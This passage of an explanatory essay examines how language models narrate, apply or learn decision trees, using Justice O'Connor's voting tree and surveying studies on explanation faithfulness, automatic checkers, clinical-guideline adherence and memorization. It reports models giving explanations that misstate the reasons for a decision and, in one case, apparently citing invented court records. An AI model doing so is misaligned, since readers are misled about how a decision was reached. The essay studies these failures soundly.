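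A better pair is precision against the path, which measures whether the text cites only answers that the tree used, and recall against the minimal explanation, which measures whether it cites enough of them. The complete path and the correct short version get full marks on both, but the other two texts do not. If a case has several minimal explanations, as *Grutter* does, the scorer should use only those whose conditions all lie on the path.

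Someone still has to turn the prose into a list of conditions. This requires rules for borderline wording, such as whether "the case came from the Ninth Circuit" counts as saying that it came from outside the four listed circuits. Researchers often leave the extraction to another LLM. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. A gap of a few points between two narrators can therefore come from extraction errors alone.

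### Audits of narrated feature attributions

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured error rates for narrated feature attributions, and those rates do not carry over to narrated tree paths. The tasks are similar, since the LLM receives a short, exact record and has to put it into words, but the records contain different information. The attributions come from SHAP, a method that gives each feature a signed number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction, averaged over combinations of the other features. An attribution therefore has a sign and a rank but no threshold. A tree path lists thresholds and answers without ranking the features.

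Van den Bulck and colleagues trained models that combine many trees to predict bad credit risk, staff turnover, and failure at school and in the bar exam. They selected 100 people who had received an unfavorable decision from each of the four datasets. Five LLMs received each person's data, including attributes such as sex and age, along with the three largest attributions, and wrote an explanation for that person. The table gives the share of statements with the right feature value, the right direction of influence and the right order of importance.

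| Model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied values fairly reliably, but the small ones did much worse at stating whether a feature had counted for or against the person. In 86% of all such errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The two smallest models made this mistake with more than half of the helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

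These errors often followed common sense. In the staff turnover data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favor. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. Women in the data more often had one to five years of experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

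In a third of the school cases, all three top features pointed toward passing, so nothing in the attributions supported the decision to assign extra classes. Both Mistral models described strengths as risks in these cases, and in one case wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-3.5 similarly described a wide petal as narrow to justify the wrong species.

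O'Connor's tree also has a counterintuitive split at question 3, which leads to "reverse" if the United States is the respondent. The federal government usually does well in the Supreme Court, so an LLM might say that having the United States as respondent favors affirming. If LLMs tend to err where a tree is counterintuitive, their explanations will be less accurate in the cases where readers need them most.

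*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an extreme case. The system estimated a 94% chance of default for an applicant with an income of $92,000 seeking a $92,000 loan for a business venture. Phi-2, a small and fairly old Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, received the main attributions and wrote the explanation. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income, venture plans and rented home as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, only renting, of these four, had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The explanation also omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

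The prompt had told Phi-2 to translate the supplied factors instead of making its own inferences. Pratama and Tseng also used a setting that makes the model produce the same text every time, so it repeated the same errors. They report a single case and do not estimate a failure rate. The 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 suggest that larger models would seldom do this badly. But Pratama and Tseng chose Phi-2 because it runs on the same ordinary hardware as the credit model, and other developers will have the same reason to prefer small models.

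### The round-trip test for a whole tree

To check a restatement of the whole tree, such as the National Institute of Justice's four sentences, which has no single path to compare with, a person or a second LLM can turn the prose back into code without seeing the original tree. A program then runs both versions on every possible combination of inputs. Wherever they disagree, a reader who followed the prose would get the wrong forecast.

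O'Connor's tree has four yes-or-no questions, which give 16 combinations of answers. A restatement that left out the question about the respondent would change the forecast for only one combination, a conservative ruling from an unlisted circuit on an unlisted issue, with the United States as respondent. A few hand-picked test cases could easily omit that combination.

To detect an error inside one of the lists, such as "2nd District" for Second Circuit, the program needs the original values, because yes-or-no answers are too coarse. With two directions, 13 circuits, two kinds of respondent and, say, 12 issue areas, there are 2 × 13 × 2 × 12 = 624 combinations. Code that took "2nd District" and "3rd District" literally would get 32 of them wrong and agree with the tree on 94.9%. All 32 errors would be among the 48 combinations with a conservative ruling from the Second or Third Circuit, so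 the restatement would be wrong for two-thirds of that group. The list of disagreements is therefore more informative than the percentage, which also gives rare and common cases equal weight.

The translation back into code is the weak point of the test. A translator who knows American courts will silently correct "District" to "Circuit", and the program will then report perfect agreement. A careless translator will introduce disagreements that the prose did not cause. Two independent translations help expose careless mistakes, but both translators may make the same correction, so someone should also compare the wording of the lists directly.

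*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) makes a related comparison for statutes. Nine LLMs each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of logical conditions. Because the models worded and divided the conditions differently, one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the conditions that meant the same thing. A SAT solver, a program that finds inputs satisfying a logical formula, then searched for every combination of inputs on which two versions gave different results. Roughly half of the 304 pairs with enough matching structure agreed on every input. The number of disagreements was almost unrelated to how much of a pair's structure matched (a rank correlation of 0.09).

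The method turns a difference in logic into a concrete case that a lawyer can judge. For Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, it produced a case in which police would use a system to infer people's race from their faces. Four of the LLMs' versions prohibited the system and four did not, because they read an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about that exception. But Vernie and Grabmair compare versions only with each other, so the method misses an error that two versions share. Someone checking a restated tree can avoid this by comparing every version with the original.

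*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compared generated decision models with the official originals, which are used by a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit. GPT-5.1 wrote the generated versions from the legal text and a list of the required inputs and outputs. Across 58 models and 13,080 combinations of inputs, these versions gave the official outcome 51–53% of the time on average. One version, about noise from wind turbines, scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity to the original but gave the same outcome only 30% of the time. Another, about alarm systems, scored 0.37 but gave the same outcome for every combination.

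GPT-5.1 had to work out the rules from legislation, which is much harder than restating a finished tree, so these rates probably overstate the errors in restatements. The wind turbine example is still a good reason not to accept a restatement just because it looks like the original.

A restatement can also pass the round-trip test but misdescribe the tree's paths. For example, a description of the reordered version of O'Connor's tree would do this. If the restatement is meant to give the order of the questions, the checker has to compare the splits as well as the forecasts.

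### Templates, automatic checks and revision

The simplest protection is to replace the LLM with a template, which has fixed sentences with blanks that the code fills from the path. The explanation can then contain an invented reason only if someone wrote it into the template. Readers in the experiment by Ziems and colleagues learned little from a template that listed one split after another, but a better template could give the minimal explanation in ordinary English. O'Connor's tree has only five leaves, so a lawyer could cover every case by writing and checking five short explanations by hand. An LLM is more useful for a tree with hundreds of leaves or for readers who need different levels of detail.

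Another option is to let the LLM write freely and have a program check the result. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, did this for industrial sensors. Fixed rules decide whether a strange reading comes from the process itself, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, and an LLM explains the decision. The program accepts the explanation only if it meets six conditions:

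- it is in the required format
- it names the cause that the rules chose
- every number in it occurs in the evidence
- the action it recommends fits the cause
- it does not assert a different cause
- it has no more than 80 words

If an explanation fails the checks, the reader gets a template instead. Four small and medium-sized LLMs wrote 1,300 explanations of 260 incidents, and 1,296 passed. The other four were each missing a bracket. The prompt stated the requirements and the models almost always met them, so the checks mainly guard against a worse model or prompt in the future.

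Some explanations passed the checks but were not faithful to the evidence. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts and found 46 faithful. The other four all came from one model with 7 billion parameters, which, for example, described growing noise as a constant bias. The program also checks only whether a number occurs in the evidence, not whether the text uses it correctly. Two explanations presented the 40 seconds between an alarm and a decision as the length of time a value had been stuck.

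An explanation can also pass by avoiding specifics. The smallest model quoted a measurement from the evidence in only 14% of its explanations, compared with 65% for the largest, and mostly restated the definition of the cause. On the path scores, such texts contain no false conditions but have almost no recall. Developers can also require completeness. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit that requires every cited feature to appear in the prose with its value and signed contribution. Pratama and Tseng propose checking which features the text cites, in which direction, and whether it names the largest factor. Any of these three checks would have blocked Phi-2's explanation.

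In 26 of Klymenko's 260 incidents, the rules gave the wrong cause, and every accepted explanation repeated it. This is correct for a text that reports a decision, just as a faithful explanation of the *Grutter* forecast has to explain "reverse". But it means the checks protect readers from an unfaithful explanation, not from a wrong forecast. Letting the LLMs decide would have been worse, because given the same evidence they named the right cause in only 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the fixed rules.

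A strict checker can also reject true claims. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had LLMs explain the output of a program that picks the best credit cards for a household. The LLM had to list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and readers saw only the claims that passed the check. Before any correction, 19.7% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 52.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims passed.

Gupta calls these rejection rates, not rates of false statements. The checker rejected "2400.0" when the record had "2400.00", and most failures came from citing the wrong type of evidence. The checker also missed some errors because it examined only the LLM's list, so a number that appeared only in the prose went unchecked. For a tree, the program should therefore check the sentences themselves as well as the splits that the LLM lists as used.

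When a text fails, the program can send it back to the language model with a list of the errors. In Gupta's experiment, one revision raised the share of claims that passed to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet's revised explanations contained about 0.5 fewer verified claims on average, so part of its improvement came from writing less. A second revision brought no clear gain.

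Revision worked much better in He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. They started with 100 explanations of feature attributions. An LLM extracted the value, direction and rank of each feature from the text, a simple program compared these details with the record, and the LLM rewrote any explanation with an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

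More elaborate feedback did not help. When another LLM call gave the narrator instructions for fixing each error, 9 unfaithful explanations remained after two revisions. Each version of the system ran only once, so the difference may be partly luck. Adding a critic to make the prose smoother lowered the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets. It would be safer to edit a narrated path for style first and check its facts last.

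The same kind of LLM that wrote the text also extracted its contents, and sometimes extracted them incorrectly. He and Martens had five different LLMs extract the contents and took a majority vote, which improved the results for four of the five narrators. Their scoring also counts a value as correct when the text gives only a vague word such as "many". A narrator could therefore remove an error by using less specific wording, as with the petals described only as "high".

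These remedies work best together. For O'Connor's tree, a program could check that the text states the right forecast, that every condition in it matches an answer on the path, and that the conditions guarantee the forecast. If the text failed, the program could allow one or two revisions and then use the template. It might still extract conditions from the prose incorrectly or miss reasons that are not conditions at all.

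### Background knowledge in the explanation

Ziems and colleagues wanted their explanations to include background knowledge. They argued that a template can include the fact that a flower's petals were wider than 0.8 cm, but not the reason petal width helps to distinguish the species. Evaluators rated the quality of GPT-4's explanations as high 52% of the time, compared with 30% for the template's, and also rated their use of background knowledge more highly. The higher quiz scores could be due to this knowledge, but GPT-4's explanations also had simpler wording, and the experiment did not test the two separately.

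Their illustration contains an error. They describe an LLM explaining that virginica tends to have longer and wider petals and sepals than the other two species, but in the iris data setosa has the widest sepals, averaging about 3.4 cm compared with 3.0 cm for virginica. The claim sounds right because virginica is larger in the other three measurements, and comparing the explanation with the tree's path would not have caught the error.

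People who read such additions may become more confident without understanding more. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that longer LLM-written explanations gave people no advantage over learning a strategy by themselves. Short expert explanations focused on the core rule helped learners who had started out stronger, though this finding was exploratory. Neither study concerned tree paths, but both give reason to doubt that adding material improves understanding.

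Labeling background as separate from the model's reasons should prevent the worst misunderstanding, but an LLM may still present background as a reason. Van den Bulck and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini in the prompt that the school model had not used the students' health. The LLM still mentioned health in 27.9% of the explanations for students in poorer health, and nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome.

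In the bar exam data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added, correctly, that gender and race had played no role in the decision. This disclaimer used up part of the 250-word limit for each explanation. Explanations with it mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without it. Non-white applicants received the disclaimer about three times as often as white applicants, so their explanations tended to leave out more of these features.

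Background is most justified when it explains a term the reader needs. A client may not know what a circuit is, or that "reverse" means a win for the petitioner. A developer can write these definitions once, check them and place them after the tree's reasons. Asking an LLM to explain why a split matters is riskier, because the tree doesn't contain the answer. If the prompt asked why O'Connor's tree singles out the Second, Third, D.C. and Federal Circuits, an LLM could easily write a paragraph about their expertise or reputation, although Sherry found nothing the four had in common.

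## When the language model applies the tree itself

A developer can have the LLM apply the tree without code, by giving it Justice O'Connor's four questions as text along with the coded features of a case. The forecast can then be wrong as well as the explanation. The LLM may state every split correctly but give the opposite outcome, or reach the tree's outcome through steps that don't follow the tree.

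### Ways to leave the path

An LLM can misread a condition in the tree. Kastellec's libel tree first separates cases with malice of 5 or less from the rest, so an LLM that reads this as "less than 5" sends a case with malice of exactly 5 down the wrong branch. An LLM can also continue past the point where the tree stops, which in *Grutter* is question 1. If it continued there, the forecast would still be "reverse", as with the miscoded ruling, but the same error with a liberal Second Circuit ruling would change the forecast to "affirm".

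An LLM can also depart from the tree even when it reads every question correctly. Its answer may be fixed before it writes the first step, so the splits it recites have no effect on the answer. General knowledge can also override a split that looks wrong, such as question 3. For example, an LLM could correctly answer that the United States is the respondent and still conclude "affirm".

The LLM may also remember the case. The tree forecasts "reverse" in *Grutter*, but O'Connor voted to affirm. An LLM that recites the tree and answers "affirm" is right about the case but unfaithful to the tree, and accuracy scoring would count its answer as a success. In *Gratz*, both the forecast and the vote were "reverse", so a correct answer doesn't show whether the LLM applied the tree or remembered the vote. O'Connor's tree was right about 70% of her votes that term. An LLM that ignored the tree and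 remembered every vote would be 100% accurate and would still match the tree's label 70% of the time.

### GPT-4.1 with the path but not the leaf

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, mainly study how to train a small LLM on explanations made from tree paths, but they also tried putting the path in a prompt. For each case in five medical and financial datasets, they gave GPT-4.1 the case's features and its path through a trained tree. They told the model to follow the path exactly, use no other features, write out its reasoning and then give an outcome. The table compares GPT-4.1's accuracy with the tree's.

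| Dataset | Tree | GPT-4.1 without path | GPT-4.1 with path | Minimum disagreement between tree and GPT-4.1 with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 78.49% | 80.64% | 80.11% | 1.6 points |
| Diabetes | 76.62% | 77.49% | 74.89% | 1.7 points |
| Credit risk | 72.40% | 57.33% | 60.33% | 12.1 points |
| Alzheimer's disease | 73.12% | 62.06% | 70.22% | 2.9 points |
| Loan default | 77.45% | 71.82% | 72.04% | 5.4 points |

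The last column follows from the accuracies, provided that the tree and the LLM faced the same test cases. Let *a* be the share of cases that the tree gets right and the LLM gets wrong, and *b* the share where the reverse happens. Cases that both get right add equally to the two accuracies, so

accuracy of tree − accuracy of LLM = *a* − *b*.

The two give different outcomes in every case counted in *a* or *b*, so

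disagreement ≥ *a* + *b* ≥ |*a* − *b*|.

On credit risk, the accuracies differ by 72.40 − 60.33 = 12.07 points, so GPT-4.1 must have disagreed with the tree on at least 12 in every 100 applicants. The disagreement could be as high as 27.60% + 39.67%, or about 67%, if the two were never wrong about the same applicant. On home loans, GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the tree, so they must have disagreed on some applicants there too. Equal accuracies would have been compatible with perfect agreement but wouldn't have proved it.

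Whether these departures count against GPT-4.1 depends on what the prompt contained. The prompt for this experiment, which Yi and colleagues print in an appendix, has fields for the features and the path but, unlike the one they used to produce training explanations, no field for the correct classification. They define a path as a list of conditions, such as "age > 26.5", so the prompt apparently left out the outcome at the leaf. They instructed GPT-4.1 to sort the steps by the outcome they supported and decide on the balance of evidence.

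A tree's forecast does not come from weighing evidence in this way. A lawyer who knew only that a ruling was conservative, that it came from an unlisted circuit and that the respondent was the United States could not know that O'Connor's tree forecasts "reverse", and might well guess "affirm". GPT-4.1 was in the same position, so its 60.33% is not evidence that it cannot follow a tree. Yi and colleagues did not test a prompt that included the leaf or the whole tree, so they go too far in concluding that paths do not work as prompts and that a model has to learn them through training.

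The experiment is better evidence that an LLM fills a gap in the rules with general knowledge, which may not fit the data. In one sample explanation, written when GPT-4.1 did have the correct answer, it calls the lack of a checking account a bad sign. In the German bank records behind this dataset, about 88% of applicants without a checking account were good risks, compared with 70% of all applicants. Answering "good" for every applicant would have scored about 70%, well above GPT-4.1's score with the path.

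The same explanation also gives the applicant's savings as between 500 and 1,000 marks, although they are between 100 and 500 in the input. The path may have contained the condition that savings were not in the higher band, and GPT-4.1 may have missed the "not".

### Following clinical guidelines

Larger tests exist in medicine because many clinical guidelines are decision trees written as prose. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to convert 2,274 guidelines into trees and to invent a patient for each path. They then gave 16 LLMs the original guideline text and a patient's description and asked for the steps and the final decision. The test covered 7,458 patients.

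Another LLM scored how well each written step matched each step of the reference path, from 0 to 1. A program then paired up the two sequences without changing their order and calculated the average mismatch:

mismatch = (1 / *K*) Σ (1 − *C*<sub>k</sub>),

where *K* is the number of pairs and *C*<sub>k</sub> is the match score of pair *k*. Suppose the reference path has two steps, and an LLM writes both correctly but adds a third that matches the second reference step at only 0.2. The three pairs cost 0, 0 and 0.8, and the mismatch is 0.27, or 27%.

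| Model | Path mismatch (lower is better) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 50.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the paths closest to the reference, but ten of the other 15 models made more correct decisions. The two versions of Qwen3-30B made the same number of correct decisions, but the thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, wrote paths much further from the reference. Some of the mismatch may arise because a model and the reference divide the same reasoning into different steps. This problem doesn't arise with O'Connor's tree, where a program can compare the answers exactly.

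In a second version of the test, the LLM had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 45.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell to 23.7%, partly because GPT-5.4 failed to complete about a quarter of the conversations in the required format. An LLM that has to find O'Connor's four answers in a case file faces some of the same difficulty, though the tree specifies what to look for. Finding the right rule in a long guideline is much harder than following four numbered questions, so these figures are a poor estimate of how accurately an LLM would apply her tree.

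Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, compared having an LLM apply the guideline with having code apply it. In their system, an LLM extracts the patient's facts, code follows the guideline's branches, and the LLM writes up the result. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the system reached the reference conclusion for 96.3% of the patients they took from Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The same LLM reached it for 83.2% when it did everything in one prompt. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 92.2% for the system and 74.3% for the single prompt.

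Five methods that used the LLM in more elaborate ways brought little or no improvement. The best raised Qwen3-8B's result to 83.7%. Another, in which several copies of the LLM play specialists who discuss the case, lowered it to 77.2%. Longer deliberation gives an LLM more chances to correct a mistake, but also more chances to follow general medical opinion instead of the guideline.

On a second benchmark, MedGUIDE, running the guideline as code made almost no difference (69.7% against 69.4% for the best LLM method). Lu and colleagues explain that the guideline often allows several treatments, so the LLM still has to choose. Code helps only as far as the rules determine the answer. Both LLMs tested have only 8 billion parameters, and the gap between code and LLMs would probably be narrower with a larger model.

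An exact scoring method should also penalize unnecessary steps. *FloCA* (2026), which studies LLMs that guide users through flowcharts in conversation, checks whether the LLM starts and ends at the right points and covers all the correct steps in order. An LLM that answered all four of O'Connor's questions for *Grutter* would pass these checks, because its list includes question 1 and ends at "reverse". *FloCA* therefore counts redundant turns separately.

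### Longer paths and changed inputs

The closest evidence on depth for recent models comes from computer programs, which branch like trees but also contain loops and calculations. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked LLMs to predict the output of 684 short programs from a public benchmark. They then changed the inputs to make ten new versions of each problem.

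| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

Accuracy generally fell as a program made more decisions to reach its output, though Gemini 3 Pro was an exception. GPT-5.2 also dropped from 99% to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. The model may have seen the published problems in training. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, so some of the gap may reflect how much reasoning those settings allowed.

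Changing the names would also be a useful test for trees. A developer could call O'Connor's features A, B, C and D and replace "reverse" and "affirm" with two arbitrary words. An LLM that followed the questions would give equivalent answers, while one that relied on knowledge of the Court could no longer use it. The effect of depth is also easy to test in this tree, which has one leaf after one question, one after two, one after three and two after four. A program can generate cases for each leaf and report label agreement and path agreement separately.

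### Past decisions beside the rules

Developers often add past cases to a prompt as examples. For O'Connor's tree, they might include *Gratz* and her vote to reverse. The example is meant to show how to apply the tree's questions, but its outcome could influence the model's answer directly.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to apply a company's or agency's written criteria to 65 refund, warranty and claim requests. Each request was shown with three past cases almost identical to it. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

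In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek denied the refund in all six trials when the past cases were labeled DENY, and approved it in all six when the same cases were labeled APPROVE. One approval came with the explanation that hot water was an advertised amenity that did not function, and cited the relevant criterion. The same rule and facts led to a denial when the labels were different, although this explanation sounds like the application of a rule.

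Warnings reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the criteria determine the outcome, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions.

The researchers also removed the labels and varied only the facts. The table shows both effects for past cases that differ from the request only on the criterion that makes that request a close call. The last column compares cases whose facts warrant approval with those whose facts warrant denial.

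| Model | Change in approvals from APPROVE labels | Change in approvals from facts that call for approval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +51.9 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +36.4 | −30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +31.3 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +23.1 | −31.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +2.3 | −25.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.6 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −7.9 | −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models in the study, Opus 5.5 and Sol, did not copy the labels, and Sol moved slightly away from them. But the facts of the past cases affected these two models most. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with a past case in which a guest had no running water. The written criteria don't require this comparison, though a careful reader might also make it. Without past cases, Sol matched the consensus of human annotators on 94.9% of the requests they had judged,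 and adding unlabeled cases of any kind lowered its agreement.

Yao and colleagues chose close calls, and the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged. O'Connor's tree has an answer for every combination of features, so past cases should have less influence on the result. They could still matter when a feature is ambiguous, such as whether a newspaper dispute is about antitrust or the First Amendment. To show the LLM how to apply the tree, a developer would do better to use invented examples labeled with the tree's output than real cases labeled with O'Connor's votes.

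Past cases can also be part of the rules. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tested a strict procedure for credit card applications. The procedure starts from a default outcome. A past case is relevant only if the new applicant has every factor in it. A relevant case with the opposite outcome defeats the default, and a more specific relevant case can defeat that case.

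For example, suppose a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history but approved one with a limited history, a low income and a stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The second case is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither a low income nor a stable job, so the procedure follows the first case and rejects the application. The good relationship does not change the outcome, even though it seems favorable.

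The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to follow this procedure and to ignore whether factors were favorable or unfavorable. The models sometimes counted the favorable and unfavorable factors anyway. When the new applicant had all ten possible factors, GPT-4o gave the procedure's outcome 28% of the time with rejection as the default and 44% with approval as the default. When an LLM extracted the factors from the past cases and code then applied the procedure, those figures rose to 98% and 96%.

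With only six factors, GPT-4o instead outperformed the system with code, getting 64% and 54% right compared with 24% and 46%. The code ran the procedure correctly, but the LLM that supplied its inputs tended to mark irrelevant past cases as relevant, and few past cases are relevant when there are only six factors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite are old models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

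### Does the LLM remember the case?

For *Grutter*, memory is an obvious possible explanation. Courts, lawyers and journalists have discussed the decision for more than twenty years, and *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that later judgments and commentary about a case can enter an LLM's training data. But there is little direct evidence about whether LLMs recall individual justices' votes, and two studies that seem relevant measure something else.

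Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases*, had models sort Supreme Court decisions by subject. After further training on the task, a DeepSeek model chose the correct subject out of 15 82.4% of the time. The model could identify the subject from the text of the decision, so despite the paper's title, the task does not test whether it had memorized who won.

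In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before then, so they could not have learned the term's decisions in training. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment. They also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

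This is evidence of general knowledge about justices, which can interfere with how an LLM applies a tree even if it has no memory of the case. In *Grutter*, an LLM that predicted O'Connor would vote with the Court's conservatives would answer "reverse", which matches the tree's label, but for a reason that isn't in the tree.

Tests for memorization in other legal tasks have mostly found little. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to choose which of five summaries fit a citation in a judicial opinion, then replaced all the case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) compares accuracy on court decisions up to 2023 with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onward, which many models could not have seen, and reports no sign of memorization.

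Two studies asked LLMs to forecast past events as if they did not know what happened next. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that legal forecasts relied less on later information than forecasts in the other areas tested. In one Social Security appeal, a method that blocked later court records gave the claimant a 15% chance of winning, while two less strict methods gave a 0% chance. The claimant lost, so all three forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

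In a case from *TEMPO* (2026), a model that had to forecast Carol Luther's disability appeal as of June 4, 2018 cited supposed court records from later that year, including an appeals court ruling against her. Luther actually won, so the model may have made up the records rather than recalled them.

Routine benefit appeals, unlike *Grutter*, are rarely discussed in public writing, so these results are weak evidence about *Grutter*. Arvin's method would need to be changed for this case, because the facts identify it even without the names. A better test would give the LLM only the coded features and the tree, then add the case name and see whether the answer changes. A second version of the tree, in which a liberal ruling leads to "affirm" at question 1, would help show whether the LLM is following the tree or recalling the case.

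| Case | Question 1 for a liberal ruling | Answer from the tree | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grutter* | Reverse (original) | Reverse | Affirm |
| *Grutter* | Affirm (altered) | Affirm | Affirm |
| *Gratz* | Reverse (original) | Reverse | Reverse |
| *Gratz* | Affirm (altered) | Affirm | Reverse |

Only the first and last rows distinguish the two. With the original tree, only the cases it predicted wrongly are informative, which are about 30% of O'Connor's votes. Altering the leaves makes the other 70% informative too.

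### Short trees and strong models

Most of these failures arguably have little to do with a tree of four questions. The clinical guidelines were long and written in prose, the refund policies were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 did not have the leaf, and the models in the credit card study are out of date. Gemini 3 Pro predicted over 99% of program outputs correctly, and many of those programs involve more work than O'Connor's tree. Today's strongest models very likely follow such a short tree almost perfectly when the features are already coded.

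This is good evidence that LLMs can follow rules. If an LLM's stated path and outcome both match the tree's, its text is also a correct account of the tree, however the LLM produced it. But as in the round-trip test, a high average can hide errors that all fall in one kind of case. An LLM that overrode question 3 only in tax cases would get 9 of that test's 624 combinations wrong, for 98.6% agreement. The 9 errors would cover every conservative tax ruling from an unlisted circuit with the United States as respondent.

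Code follows the tree exactly, takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. The LLM is more useful for assigning each case's feature values beforehand, which is how Lu and colleagues divided the work. Many current LLMs can also run code themselves, and one that ran the tree this way would only have to explain the result. A developer who still wants the LLM to work through the tree in prose can run the tree in code on the same features and reject any answer that differs, but the code then already provides the forecast.

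## When the language model is trained on explanations taken from a tree

Developers who use a tree only as a source of training data usually *fine-tune* an existing LLM, which means training it further. For Justice O'Connor's tree, one training example might pair the features of the Ninth Circuit case, a conservative civil rights ruling, with a text that answers the four questions and ends with "reverse". Fine-tuning makes the LLM more likely to write similar texts, whether or not the stated reasons produce its forecasts.

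### Correct explanations and random answers

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tested how well an LLM's answers match its explanations after it is trained on explanations taken from a tree. They generated a random tree with seven levels of splits, in which each split compares an input number with a threshold and each leaf holds a class of 0 or 1. They fine-tuned five small LLMs on 2,000 inputs and tested them on 200 new ones. They prompted each LLM with "ANSWER" to get the class alone, and with "EXPLAIN" to get the comparisons along the path, such as "0.923 < 0.5613, false", followed by the class. The LLM wrote each output without seeing the other.

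The explanations ended with the tree's class 95.5% to 100% of the time, but the answers gave that class only 45% to 56.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Training one LLM on both tasks worked no better than training a separate LLM for each.

An LLM trained this way on O'Connor's tree could write out all four questions for the Ninth Circuit case, correctly end with "reverse", and still say "affirm" when asked only for the forecast. A reader would naturally take the explanation as the reason for the forecast. The explanation would describe the tree correctly, but the LLM would not have used it to reach the forecast.

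The explanations probably did better because the LLM could work through the comparisons one at a time, while a bare answer required it to do all seven at once. The simplest remedy is to have the LLM write the explanation first and take the forecast from its last line. Cahlik and colleagues wanted a method that takes less computation than generating long reasoning texts.

### A shared list of decisions

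In this method, the LLM first writes a short sequence that encodes its decisions at the splits and the final class. It then receives a prompt containing that sequence and a command to answer or explain. The table shows the results for LLMs trained on both tasks.

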